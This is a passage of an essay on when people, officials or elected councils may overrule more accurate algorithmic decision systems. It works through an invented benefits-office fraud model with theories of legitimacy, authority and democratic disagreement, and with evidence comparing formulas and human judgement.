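# When people may overrule algorithmic decisions: democratic authority, dignity and human judgement

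## What it means to override an algorithmic decision

An algorithmic decision system is software that turns data about a case into a decision, or into a score that somebody uses to make one. Public bodies and companies use these systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a welfare payment, who waits for trial in jail, who gets a loan and who gets a job interview. Some systems apply a short list of rules that a programmer wrote, while others use statistical models that find patterns in large sets of past records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives where judges consult a risk-assessment tool when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

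Overriding an algorithmic system means rejecting or replacing what it decided or recommended. A judge who releases a defendant with a high risk score does this, and so does a legislature that forbids judges to use the scores. Overriding is easy to defend when the system performs poorly, but it is much less clear that a person, an official or a democratic public may rightly overrule a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

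### An invented benefits office

Suppose that a city's benefits office pays a housing allowance to tens of thousands of households. Every month, a model bought from a contractor scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud, and the software stops payment on any claim whose score reaches a set threshold. Suppose too that auditors have found the model right more often than the office's staff were when they did the job by hand.

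One official reviews a stopped claim and thinks the model is wrong. The claimant's score rose because she changed address three times in a year and received irregular deposits. The official has talked to her and believes her account that a fire forced her out of her flat and relatives have been sending her money. Meanwhile, the elected council that oversees the office wants to withdraw the model. Its members accept the audit, but they object to an office cutting off a household's rent money before anyone has spoken to the household.

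### From goal to appeal

Before anyone builds a model, someone has to choose a goal and something measurable to stand in for it. The office wants less fraud, but its files don't record fraud directly. They contain the findings of past investigations and a record of overpayments, some of which are honest mistakes. Whoever picks which of these the model will predict shapes every later step. This is also the time to ask whether prediction helps at all. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations often use predictions to ration scarce resources when they might serve their goals better by adding resources.

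The data are past claims, including officials' decisions and the outcomes. If investigators used to concentrate on certain districts, the files will show more fraud there, whatever the true rates. An office that buys a ready-made model has a further problem, because the contractor may have built it on another city's files. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, shows how badly a ready-made model can perform. Liu and colleagues report that when outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. An office can intervene by testing the model on its own past cases before using it to make decisions about payments.

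The model is a formula that a learning procedure has fitted to those files. It gives each new claim a score. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.8 means that about 80 in every 100 claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent.

The office then has to choose the score at which payment stops, and here a value judgement can easily pass for a technical setting. Write $p$ for the probability that a claim is fraudulent, $H$ for the harm of stopping an honest claimant's money, and $F$ for the harm of paying a fraudulent claim. Stopping payment carries an expected harm of $(1-p)H$, and paying carries $pF$. Stopping is the lesser harm only when $pF > (1-p)H$, which rearranges to:

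$$p > \frac{H}{H+F}$$

If leaving an honest family without rent money is as bad as paying a cheat, the cut-off for refusing payment belongs at a 0.5 probability of cheating. Someone who thinks the first harm is nine times worse will put it at 0.9. Data can't settle how much worse one harm is than the other. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, make the same point about software that predicts reoffending. Reasonable people will weigh false alarms against missed cases differently because they disagree about what jail does to a person's work, health and family, and about how it affects everyone else.

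The action comes after the score. In the invented office the software stops the payment by itself, but in many real systems a member of staff sees the score and decides whether to act on it and how. In one large pilot, researchers randomised which employment caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions of programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers who saw them largely ignored them. The last step is the appeal, which is usually the only step open to the person whose case it is. Liu and colleagues note that decision-makers can choose whether to act on a recommendation, while the people affected can only respond, appeal or contest.

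### One case or the whole system

The official wants a single-case override, which replaces the result for one claimant and leaves the model running. The council wants a system-level override, which is a decision to change, suspend or abolish the system, or to discard all its results. Interventions early in the chain are nearly always system-level, even when they look minor. For example, moving the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 is a one-line edit, but it restarts payments to every household with a score between the two, including households that no official has ever considered.

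The two acts require different evidence. To reinstate one claimant, the official needs information about her. He doesn't need to show that the model performs poorly in general, and a good audit of the model doesn't show that she committed fraud. One wrongly stopped claim gives the council little basis for acting. It needs evidence about the model's overall results, or an objection to the whole practice that would hold even if those results were good.

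Making exceptions and withdrawing a model also have different drawbacks. Officials who make exceptions may treat two claimants with identical circumstances differently, depending on who handles the file. A council that withdraws a model will fall back on hand-written priority categories or staff discretion, which have errors and biases of their own. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative.

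Overriding individual decisions can amount to abolishing the model. An official who reinstates every claim that the model stops has in effect abolished it, probably without the authority to do so.

### Written rules, learned rules and the human's place

How much an official can do when they disagree with a system depends on where its rules came from. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish three forms of automation. In the simplest, programmers translate rules that people have already written, such as the income limits for a benefit, into code. In the second, machine learning imitates judgements that people used to make informally, as when software learns to grade essays from teachers' marks. In the third, a computer searches data for patterns that predict some outcome,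 and those patterns become the rules. The fraud model takes this third form, though the cut-off applied to its output is an ordinary rule that somebody wrote.

When programmers turn written rules into software, they can make errors, and where a policy is vague they fill the gap themselves, which amounts to making policy. Software also cannot account for facts that nobody anticipated. The chapter describes a system for allocating state-funded carers that asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. A human reviewer would have seen at once what the question was for. With a written rule, this sort of correction is always possible in principle, because someone wrote the rule for a purpose and an official can ask whether the result serves it. Learned rules are harder to correct this way. When a system learns from past files to count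 three addresses in a year against a claimant, no council has decided that it should, so an official who disagrees cannot appeal to the intention of whoever wrote the rule.

Systems also differ in how much control a person has while they run. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher applies terms from the debate about military drones to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the software picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it sorts the data continuously and issues recommendations or even summonses on its own, but officials supervise it and can decline to follow it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises or intervenes. The benefits official is on the loop if he has the power to restart a payment and out of it if he doesn't. He would be in the loop if the software had to wait for his signature before stopping any money.

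These labels describe formal powers, but Danaher cautions that some systems rely on factors too complex for anyone to put into words. An official may formally be in the loop of such a system and still be unable to second-guess its results.

### Correct, legitimate, authoritative, accepted

A decision is correct if it gets the case right, for example by finding fraud only when the claimant committed it. Legitimacy is the moral right of a body or procedure to make and enforce decisions. A hacker who broke into the office's computers and cancelled only fraudulent claims would be correct every time but would have no right to cancel them. A properly constituted tribunal still has the right to rule on a case when it believes a clever liar and gets the decision wrong.

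Authority is the power to give others a duty to comply. Philosophers dispute the common assumption that legitimacy automatically brings authority with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes views on which a state may be permitted to issue commands that citizens have no obligation to obey. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, defines authority as the moral power to require action, and legitimacy as the permissibility of using coercion to enforce that requirement. In the benefits office, then, the city might be within its rights to run the model, and the official might still have no duty to treat its result as final.

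Acceptance means that people regard a decision-maker as legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense, to mean a belief that subjects hold about their rulers, and much social science has followed him. Surveys can measure how widely people hold this belief, but can't by themselves show that it is true.

Danaher sorts accounts of what gives a body the moral right to decide into three schools. Pure instrumentalists hold that a procedure's legitimacy depends only on its outcomes. Danaher doubts in a footnote that anyone holds the pure version of this view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Arneson as a fairly clear example. Arneson holds that institutions are legitimate to the degree that they approach an ideal egalitarian distribution, so unequal political power would not make them less legitimate if it brought society closer to that ideal.

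Pure proceduralists hold that a decision's legitimacy depends only on how people reach it. Thomas Christiano, in a 1996 account of deliberative democracy, holds that whatever citizens decide after discussion and voting under the right conditions is legitimate because they decided it that way. Proceduralists usually argue that people disagree too deeply about good outcomes to share a standard for judging them, so they can only settle the disagreement fairly. Estlund replies that tossing a coin is fair too. On his own mixed view, every qualified point of view must be able to accept the procedure as better than random at finding good answers, and as the best or nearly the best available for doing so.

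Danaher also favours a mixed view, in which both outcomes and procedure count. He argues that if only outcomes counted, cruelty to witnesses might be justified whenever it produced more accurate verdicts. A purely procedural view, on the other hand, would accept a respectful process that reliably ended in disaster. His argument against the purely outcome-based view, instrumentalism, is weaker than it looks, as he more or less concedes, because an instrumentalist can count the witness's suffering as an outcome. A mixed view counts the suffering whether or not it is classed as an outcome. But it doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for a better procedure, which is what the council and a defender of the model would be arguing about. Outcome-based views also seem to lead towards epistocracy, rule by those who know most, and from there to what Danaher calls algocracy, government in which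 algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions.

### Where the literature confuses them

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions often replace the question of moral right with an easier one. Some ask only whether the public perceives a system as legitimate, but the public can be mistaken. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with algorithms because people stop questioning what they use every day, computation looks objective, and firms keep the workings secret.

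Other writers treat a system as legitimate if it is fair, accurate, efficient and in expert hands, and as illegitimate if it fails on these counts. Stone and Mittelstadt reply with a distinction they take from the philosopher Seth Lazar, between who holds a power, how they use it and for what ends. Accuracy and fairness concern how a power is used and don't settle who should hold it. If you are a careful investor and your friend is a spendthrift, you would manage her money better than she does, but that gives you no right to manage it.

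The example is good, but it supports less than they suggest. Your friend's money is hers, so she has a claim to decide about it that doesn't depend on skill. Nobody in the benefits office has such a claim over public funds, and a defender of the model could say that a decision no one owns should go to whoever makes it best. Stone and Mittelstadt answer this with a different example, in which a magistrate may set your bail conditions but Joe from down the road may not, however shrewd he is. That answer will persuade people who already think that public power needs authorisation, but not a committed instrumentalist.

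Stone and Mittelstadt read selected works closely and don't try to measure how common the confusion is. Not all of these works fit the charge neatly. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call a whole class of predictive systems illegitimate by default unless developers can show that they avoid a set of recurring flaws. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Wang and colleagues treat accuracy and fairness as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. The textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan fits the charge better. It first explains that institutions need to be seen as sharing society's values, then a few paragraphs later defines legitimacy as whether using machine learning in a given setting is morally justifiable.

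Scholars still use "legitimacy" in the sociological sense. Abiri (2026) does so explicitly in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, so he is not confusing it with another sense. He agrees with Stone and Mittelstadt that good performance does not amount to authorisation, and imagines a perfectly benevolent AI that faces a crisis of legitimacy because the public never recognised its right to rule.

Whether the benefits office's model needs new authorisation is disputed. The city had legal power to stop fraudulent claims long before it bought the model, so perhaps it needs none. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued along these lines that AI creates no new demand for legitimacy when governments use it inside systems that are already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that old powers carry over, but they say that automation often creates a new relation of power, either because a new party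 has joined or because the power itself has changed. They cite COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for courts. Its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state, and judges began to rely on scores whose basis was opaque. The contractor in the benefits office is in Northpointe's position if it chose what the model predicts or where the cut-off sits. Himmelreich's view looks much stronger if the council made those choices in public and the contractor only wrote the code.

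The model, the official and the council therefore raise different questions. For the model, the question is whether people have a reason, or even a duty, to defer to its result over their own view of the case because it is right more often. For the official, it is whether he may restart one claimant's payment because of what he knows about her, when staff who trusted their own judgement in the past were wrong more often than the model is. For the council, it is whether an elected body may give up accuracy that it admits the model has, and whether its vote binds the claimants and taxpayers who would have done better had the model stayed.

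## The case for deferring to the more accurate decision-maker

### From wise rulers to accurate models

The argument for deferring to whoever is more accurate is much older than computers. Plato thought that the wise should rule, and Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for such a system into three premises:

1. Truth: political decisions can be better or worse by standards that don't depend on how anyone reached them.
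2. Knowledge: a relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do.
3. Authority: their better knowledge warrants their having political authority over everyone else.

Estlund rejects the conclusion, but he sees a problem with denying that politics has better and worse answers. If nothing is just or unjust until people have voted on it, a campaigner who calls a law unjust before the vote is confused. He also finds the knowledge premise hard to deny, because it requires only that the experts be somewhat better informed and act in as good faith as a typical citizen. He objects to the authority premise, since knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss. His earlier essay *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993) gives a milder form of that premise, in which knowledge is a strong moral reason for holding power but other moral reasons could outweigh it.

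Danaher follows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in pointing out that epistocracy need not involve a permanent ruling class, because a group might know better only about a narrow set of decisions, and only for a while. An algorithm can therefore easily take the experts' place in the argument. Even if the benefits office's fraud model isn't wise, one can argue that there are correct and incorrect decisions about housing claims, that the model reaches the correct ones more often than the staff do, and that whoever does so should decide. It would follow that the model should decide and the staff should leave its results alone.

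Replacing Estlund's experts with a model makes the knowledge premise easier to test, because auditors can count the model's errors. But the original premise is that experts know what ought to be done, whereas an audit shows only that a model is good at predicting what the files record. Somebody else still has to choose the goal and the cut-off.

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks he can defend epistocracy without the authority premise. In a passage reproduced in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he grants that a nutritionist may not force a diet on you, however good it would be for you. He argues instead that people who are incompetent or unreasonable about politics shouldn't hold power over others. On this view, a benefits claimant would have grounds to complain about a careless official whether or not the model has any right to decide. But competence is a threshold, so an official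 who is right 85 times in 100 doesn't become incompetent because the city buys a model that is right 90 times in 100.

### Formulas against experts

The evidence that formulas predict better than people starts with the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula is better at using a set of facts about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will recover. The clinician thinks the facts over, while the formula combines them in a fixed way. Only about twenty comparisons existed at the time, and they favoured the formula.

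Many more studies followed. In 1996, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas almost always matched or beat human judgement. Four years later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl gave a lower figure for clinicians in a 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, saying that they did better in no more than 5% of studies.

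These results favour formulas, but less strongly than people often assume. In more than half of the studies, the formula had no substantial advantage. In those cases, the reason to use a formula is that it is cheaper and more consistent than an expert who does about as well.

The reviews also have limited relevance to the official and his claimant. They cover human health and behaviour, although the debate has long extended to public administration. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Grove and Meehl also compare two ways of combining a given set of data. People seem to be good at collecting information but worse at combining it, so this comparison doesn't settle what to do when an official has learned a fact that was not in the model's data.

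The reviews also don't show that a modern machine-learning system beats a simple formula. Wang and colleagues describe a test of COMPAS, the court risk tool, in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as the software did. A linear formula with two inputs came close to matching COMPAS, which had access to 137. They also cite work in which well-designed scoring formulas that a person can work out by hand did essentially as well as machine learning across a range of tasks. Where a simple formula does as well, accuracy is no reason for the benefits office to buy an opaque model, and the council could instead adopt a points table that any official can read.

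### Raz on when to defer

If the model is more accurate, it may be sensible for the official to follow it, but that does not by itself create a duty to do so. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how such a duty might arise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do, which he called the service conception of authority. His normal justification thesis holds that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if that person would follow the reasons that apply to him better by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

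The official has reason to pay honest claimants and refuse fraudulent ones. If he does that more reliably by following the model, Raz's thesis supports treating the model's results as binding. But this support can vary from person to person. Raz thought a government could have authority over most people about the safety of medicines and none over an expert pharmacologist. The model might likewise bind a new recruit but not a colleague who has worked with displaced families for twenty years.

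Raz also held that a directive has to present somebody's view of how its subjects should act. A fraud score of 0.83 doesn't express anyone's view of how the official should act. If anything binds the official, it is the city's instruction to act on the score, and any authority belongs to the city.

According to Raz's pre-emption thesis, a directive accepted as binding replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, rather than being weighed alongside them. His argument is about track records. If the official reconsiders every stopped claim, counts the model's result as one consideration among several, and follows his own conclusion whenever he still disagrees, the model will change his decision only where he was already close to agreeing with it. In all other cases, he will repeat the errors that made the model worth following.

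This seems to leave him helpless when the model goes badly wrong. Raz replies by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by less than one. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone adds up the column again. Raz leaves open whether clear mistakes release people from a directive. But he argues that an authority could still do its job with an exception for clear mistakes, because people can spot them without redoing the work. An exception for great mistakes would make everyone decide every case afresh to find out whether it applied.

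If the software has merged the claimant's file with that of someone who has the same name, the mistake is clear, and the official can restart her payment without trusting his own judgement over the model's. Her account of the fire is harder to assess, because he believes it on the strength of finding her convincing, and his office used to get that kind of judgement wrong more often than the model does. A dated report from the fire brigade would bring the case much closer to a clear mistake. The loss of her rent money shows how serious a mistake would be, but it isn't evidence that the model has made one.

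Raz later added the condition that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. Many people would rather choose their own spouse badly than have a stranger choose well for them. This condition gives the official little reason not to defer, since the official is deciding about somebody else's rent. It could give the council a stronger reason if citizens have a claim to run their common affairs that resembles a person's claim to run her own life.

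### Counting overrides

When a decision is a plain yes or no, Raz's point about track records has an exact form. If the official rejects the model's answer, one of them is right and the other is wrong. A good override turns an error into a correct decision, and a bad one does the reverse. So if he overrides $n$ decisions and a share $p$ of those overrides are right, the number of correct decisions changes by:

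$$np - n(1-p) = n(2p-1)$$

Suppose a person overrides an algorithm 100 times, and each override has probability $p$ of being correct. With $p = 0.4$, they correct 40 errors and introduce 60 on average, a net loss of 20 correct decisions. With $p = 0.6$ they gain 20, and with $p = 0.5$ they break even.

The official's general accuracy can be much higher than $p$, though the two are easily confused. Suppose that the model is right on 900 claims out of 1,000 and that the official, working alone, would be right on 850. They disagree on 150 claims, of which the model is right on 100 and the official on 50. If he overrides the model every time they disagree, $p$ is one third, and the office decides 850 claims correctly instead of 900 because he has in effect replaced the model with himself.

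But suppose he overrides only the 40 of the 150 for which he has documents, and is right about 28 of them. Now $p$ is 0.7 and the office gains 16 correct decisions, for a total of 916, which is more than he or the model would have made alone.

The model's better record is therefore a strong reason not to override it at every disagreement, but a weak reason not to override it selectively. The value of selective overriding depends largely on whether officials can tell when they are right and the model is wrong, which is a question for field studies. Strict pre-emption would lose the 16 extra correct decisions unless the exception for clear mistakes happened to cover the right cases.

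The count above also treats all errors as equally bad. Let $H$ again be the harm of stopping an honest claimant's money and $F$ the harm of paying a fraudulent claim. If the official restarts $n$ stopped payments and is right about a share $p$, he reduces total harm by:

$$n\,[pH - (1-p)F]$$

This is positive when $p > F/(H+F)$. If $H$ is nine times $F$, he needs to be right just over one time in ten. If $F$ is one unit of harm, the 100 overrides at $p = 0.4$ still leave the office with 20 fewer correct decisions, but they prevent 360 units of harm to honest households and cause 60 units through fraudulent payments. When he instead stops a payment that the model let through, $p$ has to exceed 0.9.

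This doesn't justify reinstating nearly everybody, because a properly chosen cut-off already reflects the same weights. If payments stop only at a score of 0.9 or more and the scores are well calibrated, at most about one in ten of the stopped claimants is honest. Reinstating them at random does no good, so the official has to be able to pick out the honest ones. If the office weights the harms nine to one but stops payments at 0.8, it is stopping claims that, by its own weighting, it should pay. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would fix that for everyone, including claimants whose files are never reviewed by a sympathetic official.

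### The legal case for more automation

Several legal scholars think the law puts the burden on the wrong side and protects human decision-makers who perform worse than the available machines. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people judge machines against perfection when they should compare them with whatever does the job now. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after researchers told them the human was less effective. He also points out that Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads in 2018, but the governor announced no comparable change in response.

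Woods is right to insist on a comparison, but his main example shows how hard it is to make one. He compares a national average of one crash per 492,000 miles with Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features engaged. Tesla reported its own figure, which covers only miles on which drivers chose to use the features and supervised them, while the national figure covers cars of every age on every kind of road. The gap may be real, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of it is due to the software.

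Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, defends automation on democratic grounds as well as for its accuracy. When a legislature delegates a programme to thousands of officials, some may shirk or pursue their own aims, whereas an algorithm will optimise the objective its designers give it. The designers must also state that objective mathematically, which Coglianese thinks could push legislatures to write clearer statutes. If he is right, an official who overrides the model may be departing from what elected representatives decided. Coglianese concedes that automated government could lack empathy, and he wants people to keep some way of reaching a human being.

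His democratic argument depends on who writes the model's objective. If the council leaves that to the contractor, the model will implement the contractor's choice. Wang and colleagues warn that agencies often don't notice that they are delegating policy when they buy such a system.

The strongest proposal, in Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024), is a right to an AI decision-maker, and a duty to use one, where it outperforms people. Lobel would sometimes prohibit human intervention altogether. She finds it puzzling that legislators tend to demand a human in the loop when the stakes are high, because high stakes also make the human's extra mistakes more harmful. She wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on current performance, how widely each can be made available, how opaque each is, how easily anyone can trace its failures, how well it can improve, and who is liable for it.

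Lobel has a good precedent in aviation, where commercial aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Everyone agrees that the aircraft shouldn't collide, and an altimeter measures what matters. Lobel extends the argument to child welfare, citing a study by Amit Haim which found that algorithmic tools improved caseworkers' abilities and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. That is evidence for giving caseworkers a tool, but not for forbidding them to disagree with it.

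Another defence draws on the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, which depends on decisions reflecting what people want, and output legitimacy, which depends on decisions solving common problems. Populist politicians appeal to the popular will while weakening courts and minority rights, so someone who cares about outputs might welcome algorithms that keep policy tied to agreed goals and protected rights. This defence is strongest when citizens still choose which questions to automate and can challenge the results. Without that control, it repeats the argument for epistocracy and has the same problem, that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to decide.

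### When the model predicts the wrong thing

All of these arguments assume that a model that accurately predicts its target also accurately predicts what matters. Wang and colleagues challenge that assumption for predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. Optum's ImpactPro, for example, helps decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk. It predicts healthcare costs, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and still have low costs. Pretrial tools predict arrests because nobody can observe crime directly, but heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. A tool can therefore predict costs or arrests very accurately and still be wrong about who needs care or who is dangerous.

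Coglianese compares algorithms to thermometers. An inspector who fines a food company for warm storage doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, but only has to show that it gives accurate readings. The comparison is fair for software that measures the legally relevant fact. It doesn't fit the fraud model, because auditors can check that model only against what past investigators recorded.

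A poor target can even reverse the result of counting overrides. Suppose that the office records 60 of 100 overrides as wrong because an overpayment later came to light, and that 25 of the 60 overpayments were honest mistakes. According to the records, $p$ is 0.4 and the overrides reduced the number of correct decisions by 20. If the aim was to stop fraud, $p$ was 0.65 and the overrides increased the number by 30. Auditors who relied on the records would then discipline an official whose overrides had improved the office's decisions.

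Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that auditors later use to check it. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* gives the example of unemployment, where a seemingly accurate prediction of high risk can become self-fulfilling. In the benefits office, a family that loses its allowance may have to move again and miss the investigator's letters. If the office treats silence as a sign of fraud, it will count the model's prediction as correct, even though acting on that prediction helped cause the silence.

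In other cases the measurement is fine but people disagree about the goal. Some council members may want to minimise fraudulent payments, while others want no honest family to lose its home. Wang and colleagues observe that for most applications there is no consensus even on how much accuracy is enough. The truth premise still allows a defender of the model to say that one side is right, but an audit can't show which. The model's greater accuracy made it a good substitute for Estlund's experts, but that accuracy doesn't extend to choosing between goals.

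The scope of this criticism is debatable. Wang and colleagues examined eight systems for seven flaws, including poor targets, unrepresentative training data and a lack of ways to contest decisions, and found some evidence of every flaw in every system. But much of that evidence is partial and comes from closely related systems or from their own analysis. They also chose the eight for their importance and available documentation, so the sample can't show how common the flaws are elsewhere. In an early draft, they concluded that such systems are presumptively illegitimate. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they say instead that the flaws cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms, which fits their evidence better.

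The hypothetical fraud model is a borderline case even under their definition, which requires a future outcome, because fraud on a current claim is a present fact. The problem of the poor target still applies to it.

Officials who decide without an algorithm also rely on arrests, past costs and old investigation files, and usually nobody measures how often they are wrong. Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a system before anyone uses it, while Woods and Lobel would ask anyone who insists on keeping a human decision-maker to justify that choice. Both demands seem reasonable, and an office could meet both by testing its staff and the model on the same local cases, against an outcome that the council has publicly agreed is important.

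If the model did better in that test, the official would have little reason to override it except in cases of clear error or the kinds of case where his own overrides had proved reliable. But greater accuracy wouldn't answer the council's objection, because its members never disputed the model's accuracy. If they have a right to withdraw the model, it must rest on other grounds.

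## Democratic authority as a reason to override

The council's most obvious claim to the right to withdraw the fraud model is that voters elected its members and did not choose the model, the contractor or the official. Winning an election doesn't make anyone a better judge of housing claims, so if it gives the council the right to reject a more accurate system, the reason must be something other than skill. Political philosophers disagree about what that reason is.

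### Why knowing better doesn't put anyone in charge

Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A neighbour who is an accountant can tell you that your tax return is full of mistakes, but she can't order you to redo it.

Estlund argues that even if everyone would be better off under expert rule, nobody has legitimate power to coerce others unless the justification for it is acceptable from every qualified point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a bigot can't veto a law against discrimination. But plenty of sensible people would reject any particular list of experts. Suppose a state gave graduates extra votes. Someone could agree that education improves political judgement and still suspect that graduates as a group share a bias that does more harm than their education does good. Estlund thinks her objection counts even if she can't prove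 the bias exists or say exactly what it is. Equal votes avoid the problem because they don't require anyone to accept a ranking of citizens.

This argument applies only partly to the fraud model. Nobody can easily test whether graduates govern better, but auditors can test the model on thousands of claims, and a reasonable person could hardly deny that it predicts the office's records better than the staff did. The suspicion of hidden bias still applies, because the records themselves could be biased, and reasonable people still disagree about what the office should aim for.

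Estlund's reply therefore gives the council a strong claim to set the goal and the cut-off, but a much weaker reason to reject a model that uses sound data and pursues the council's own goal better than the staff could. Estlund also compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict has moral force, even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. On this view, a council that withdrew the model without reading the audit would have a weaker claim to obedience than one that had studied and debated it.

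### Equality and disagreement

Christiano justifies elections differently in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally, but people make mistakes, tend to favour what suits them, and disagree about what equal treatment requires. If one group imposes its own view of justice, everyone else has reason to think the group is treating them as inferiors, even if its view is correct. Christiano concludes that a society must treat people as equals in a way they can see, which he calls public equality. Giving everyone an equal say over the law does this even when people disagree about everything else.

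On this view, a contractor who privately sets the cut-off wrongs the city's residents even if the council would have chosen the same number. The remedy might be to hold a public vote on the cut-off and keep using the model. Christiano accepts a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy and leave much of the work of achieving them to officials and experts. A model could do some of that work.

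In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron describes the circumstances of politics as a situation in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. The council is in that situation, since its members disagree about the office's goal but the office can have only one policy. Telling them to choose the policy with the best results doesn't help, because they disagree about which results are best. A majority vote gives each member's view equal weight, and the losers don't have to pretend they were mistaken.

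Waldron's argument works well for choosing the goal and deciding how to weigh errors. It is less convincing when a council member simply refuses to believe the audit, because a vote that settles what the office will do doesn't change how many claims the model got right.

Niko Kolodny, in his two-part article *Rule Over None* (2014), traces the value of democracy to a complaint about inferiority. People object to being under the power of particular other people who are not equally under theirs. When everyone has an equal opportunity to influence a decision, nobody can point to a fellow citizen as the one who rules them. At the benefits office, this complaint would be about the people who control the model. If an engineer at the contractor can change the cut-off overnight, she has power over thousands of tenants who have none over her. Either withdrawing the model or removing her control of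 the cut-off would end that power.

These arguments concern who may decide, so the council could have the right to withdraw the model and still be wrong to do it. If checking claims by hand means that more honest families lose their rent money, the members who voted for it deserve criticism, just as voters can deserve criticism for electing the worse candidate even though they are entitled to do so.

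### From voters to model

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, connect legitimacy to personal autonomy. They object to the view that political decisions are legitimate when they match the moral facts, whatever anyone believes, because it leaves out the people whom the decisions govern. They draw on the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who holds that legitimacy has to be able to settle political deliberation, at least for a while, and that moral facts can do so only through people's beliefs about them. Rubel and colleagues conclude that power becomes legitimate through processes that depend on citizens' autonomy, and that algorithmic systems can interfere with those processes.

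Voters elect the council, which passes a rule that entitles certain households to an allowance and empowers the benefits office to refuse fraudulent claims. The office hires the contractor, the contractor builds the model, and the software acts on the model's scores. At each step somebody passes on a limited power, which can't be greater than their own.

If the model's power is lent in this way, a system-level override takes it back. Someone who authorises an agent to sell her house can change her mind without proving that the agent did a bad job, although she may owe a fee. The council can likewise accept the audit in full and still withdraw the model. It has less freedom than the homeowner, though, because it holds its power on behalf of residents and owes them a reason. It also can't cancel a decision made by a higher authority. If a national law required every city to score claims for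 fraud, the council would have to ask parliament to change the law.

Democratic authority often doesn't extend to the contractor, the new party whose power Stone and Mittelstadt think needs its own justification. A council that approves "a fraud detection system" hasn't obviously approved the contractor's decision to count honest overpayments as fraud. Stone and Mittelstadt find that the consent of the people affected often can't provide the missing justification either, because the systems are opaque and people can't avoid them. A tenant who needs the allowance is hardly free to decline the scoring. They are cautiously more hopeful about democratic authorisation.

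Learned rules create a different gap in democratic authority, because nobody chose them and so nobody can have specifically authorised them. The council might reply that it approved the method of finding rules, much as a legislature sets up juries without approving each verdict. That reply is fair if someone can tell the council what rules the method found, but much weaker if nobody can, or if the contractor retrains the model three months after the vote and the rules change.

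A council can also have the right to withdraw a model but no longer be able to do so. If the staff who used to check claims have left and a contractor owns the case files, switching off the software would stop payments for everyone. To be able to withdraw the model, the council has to keep enough staff and records to manage without it.

Two examples from Rubel and colleagues show that technology can weaken democratic authority either when voters grant power or when a government uses it. PredPol, which dozens of US cities were using when they wrote, draws red boxes on a map to show police where it predicts crime, which affects how a government uses power it already has. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, built personal profiles from social media data and used them to target voters with material that other people could not easily see. Such targeting affects whether elections can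 authorise anything. If enough voters were manipulated, the council's claim to overrule the model would be in doubt.

### Why one claimant's case is different

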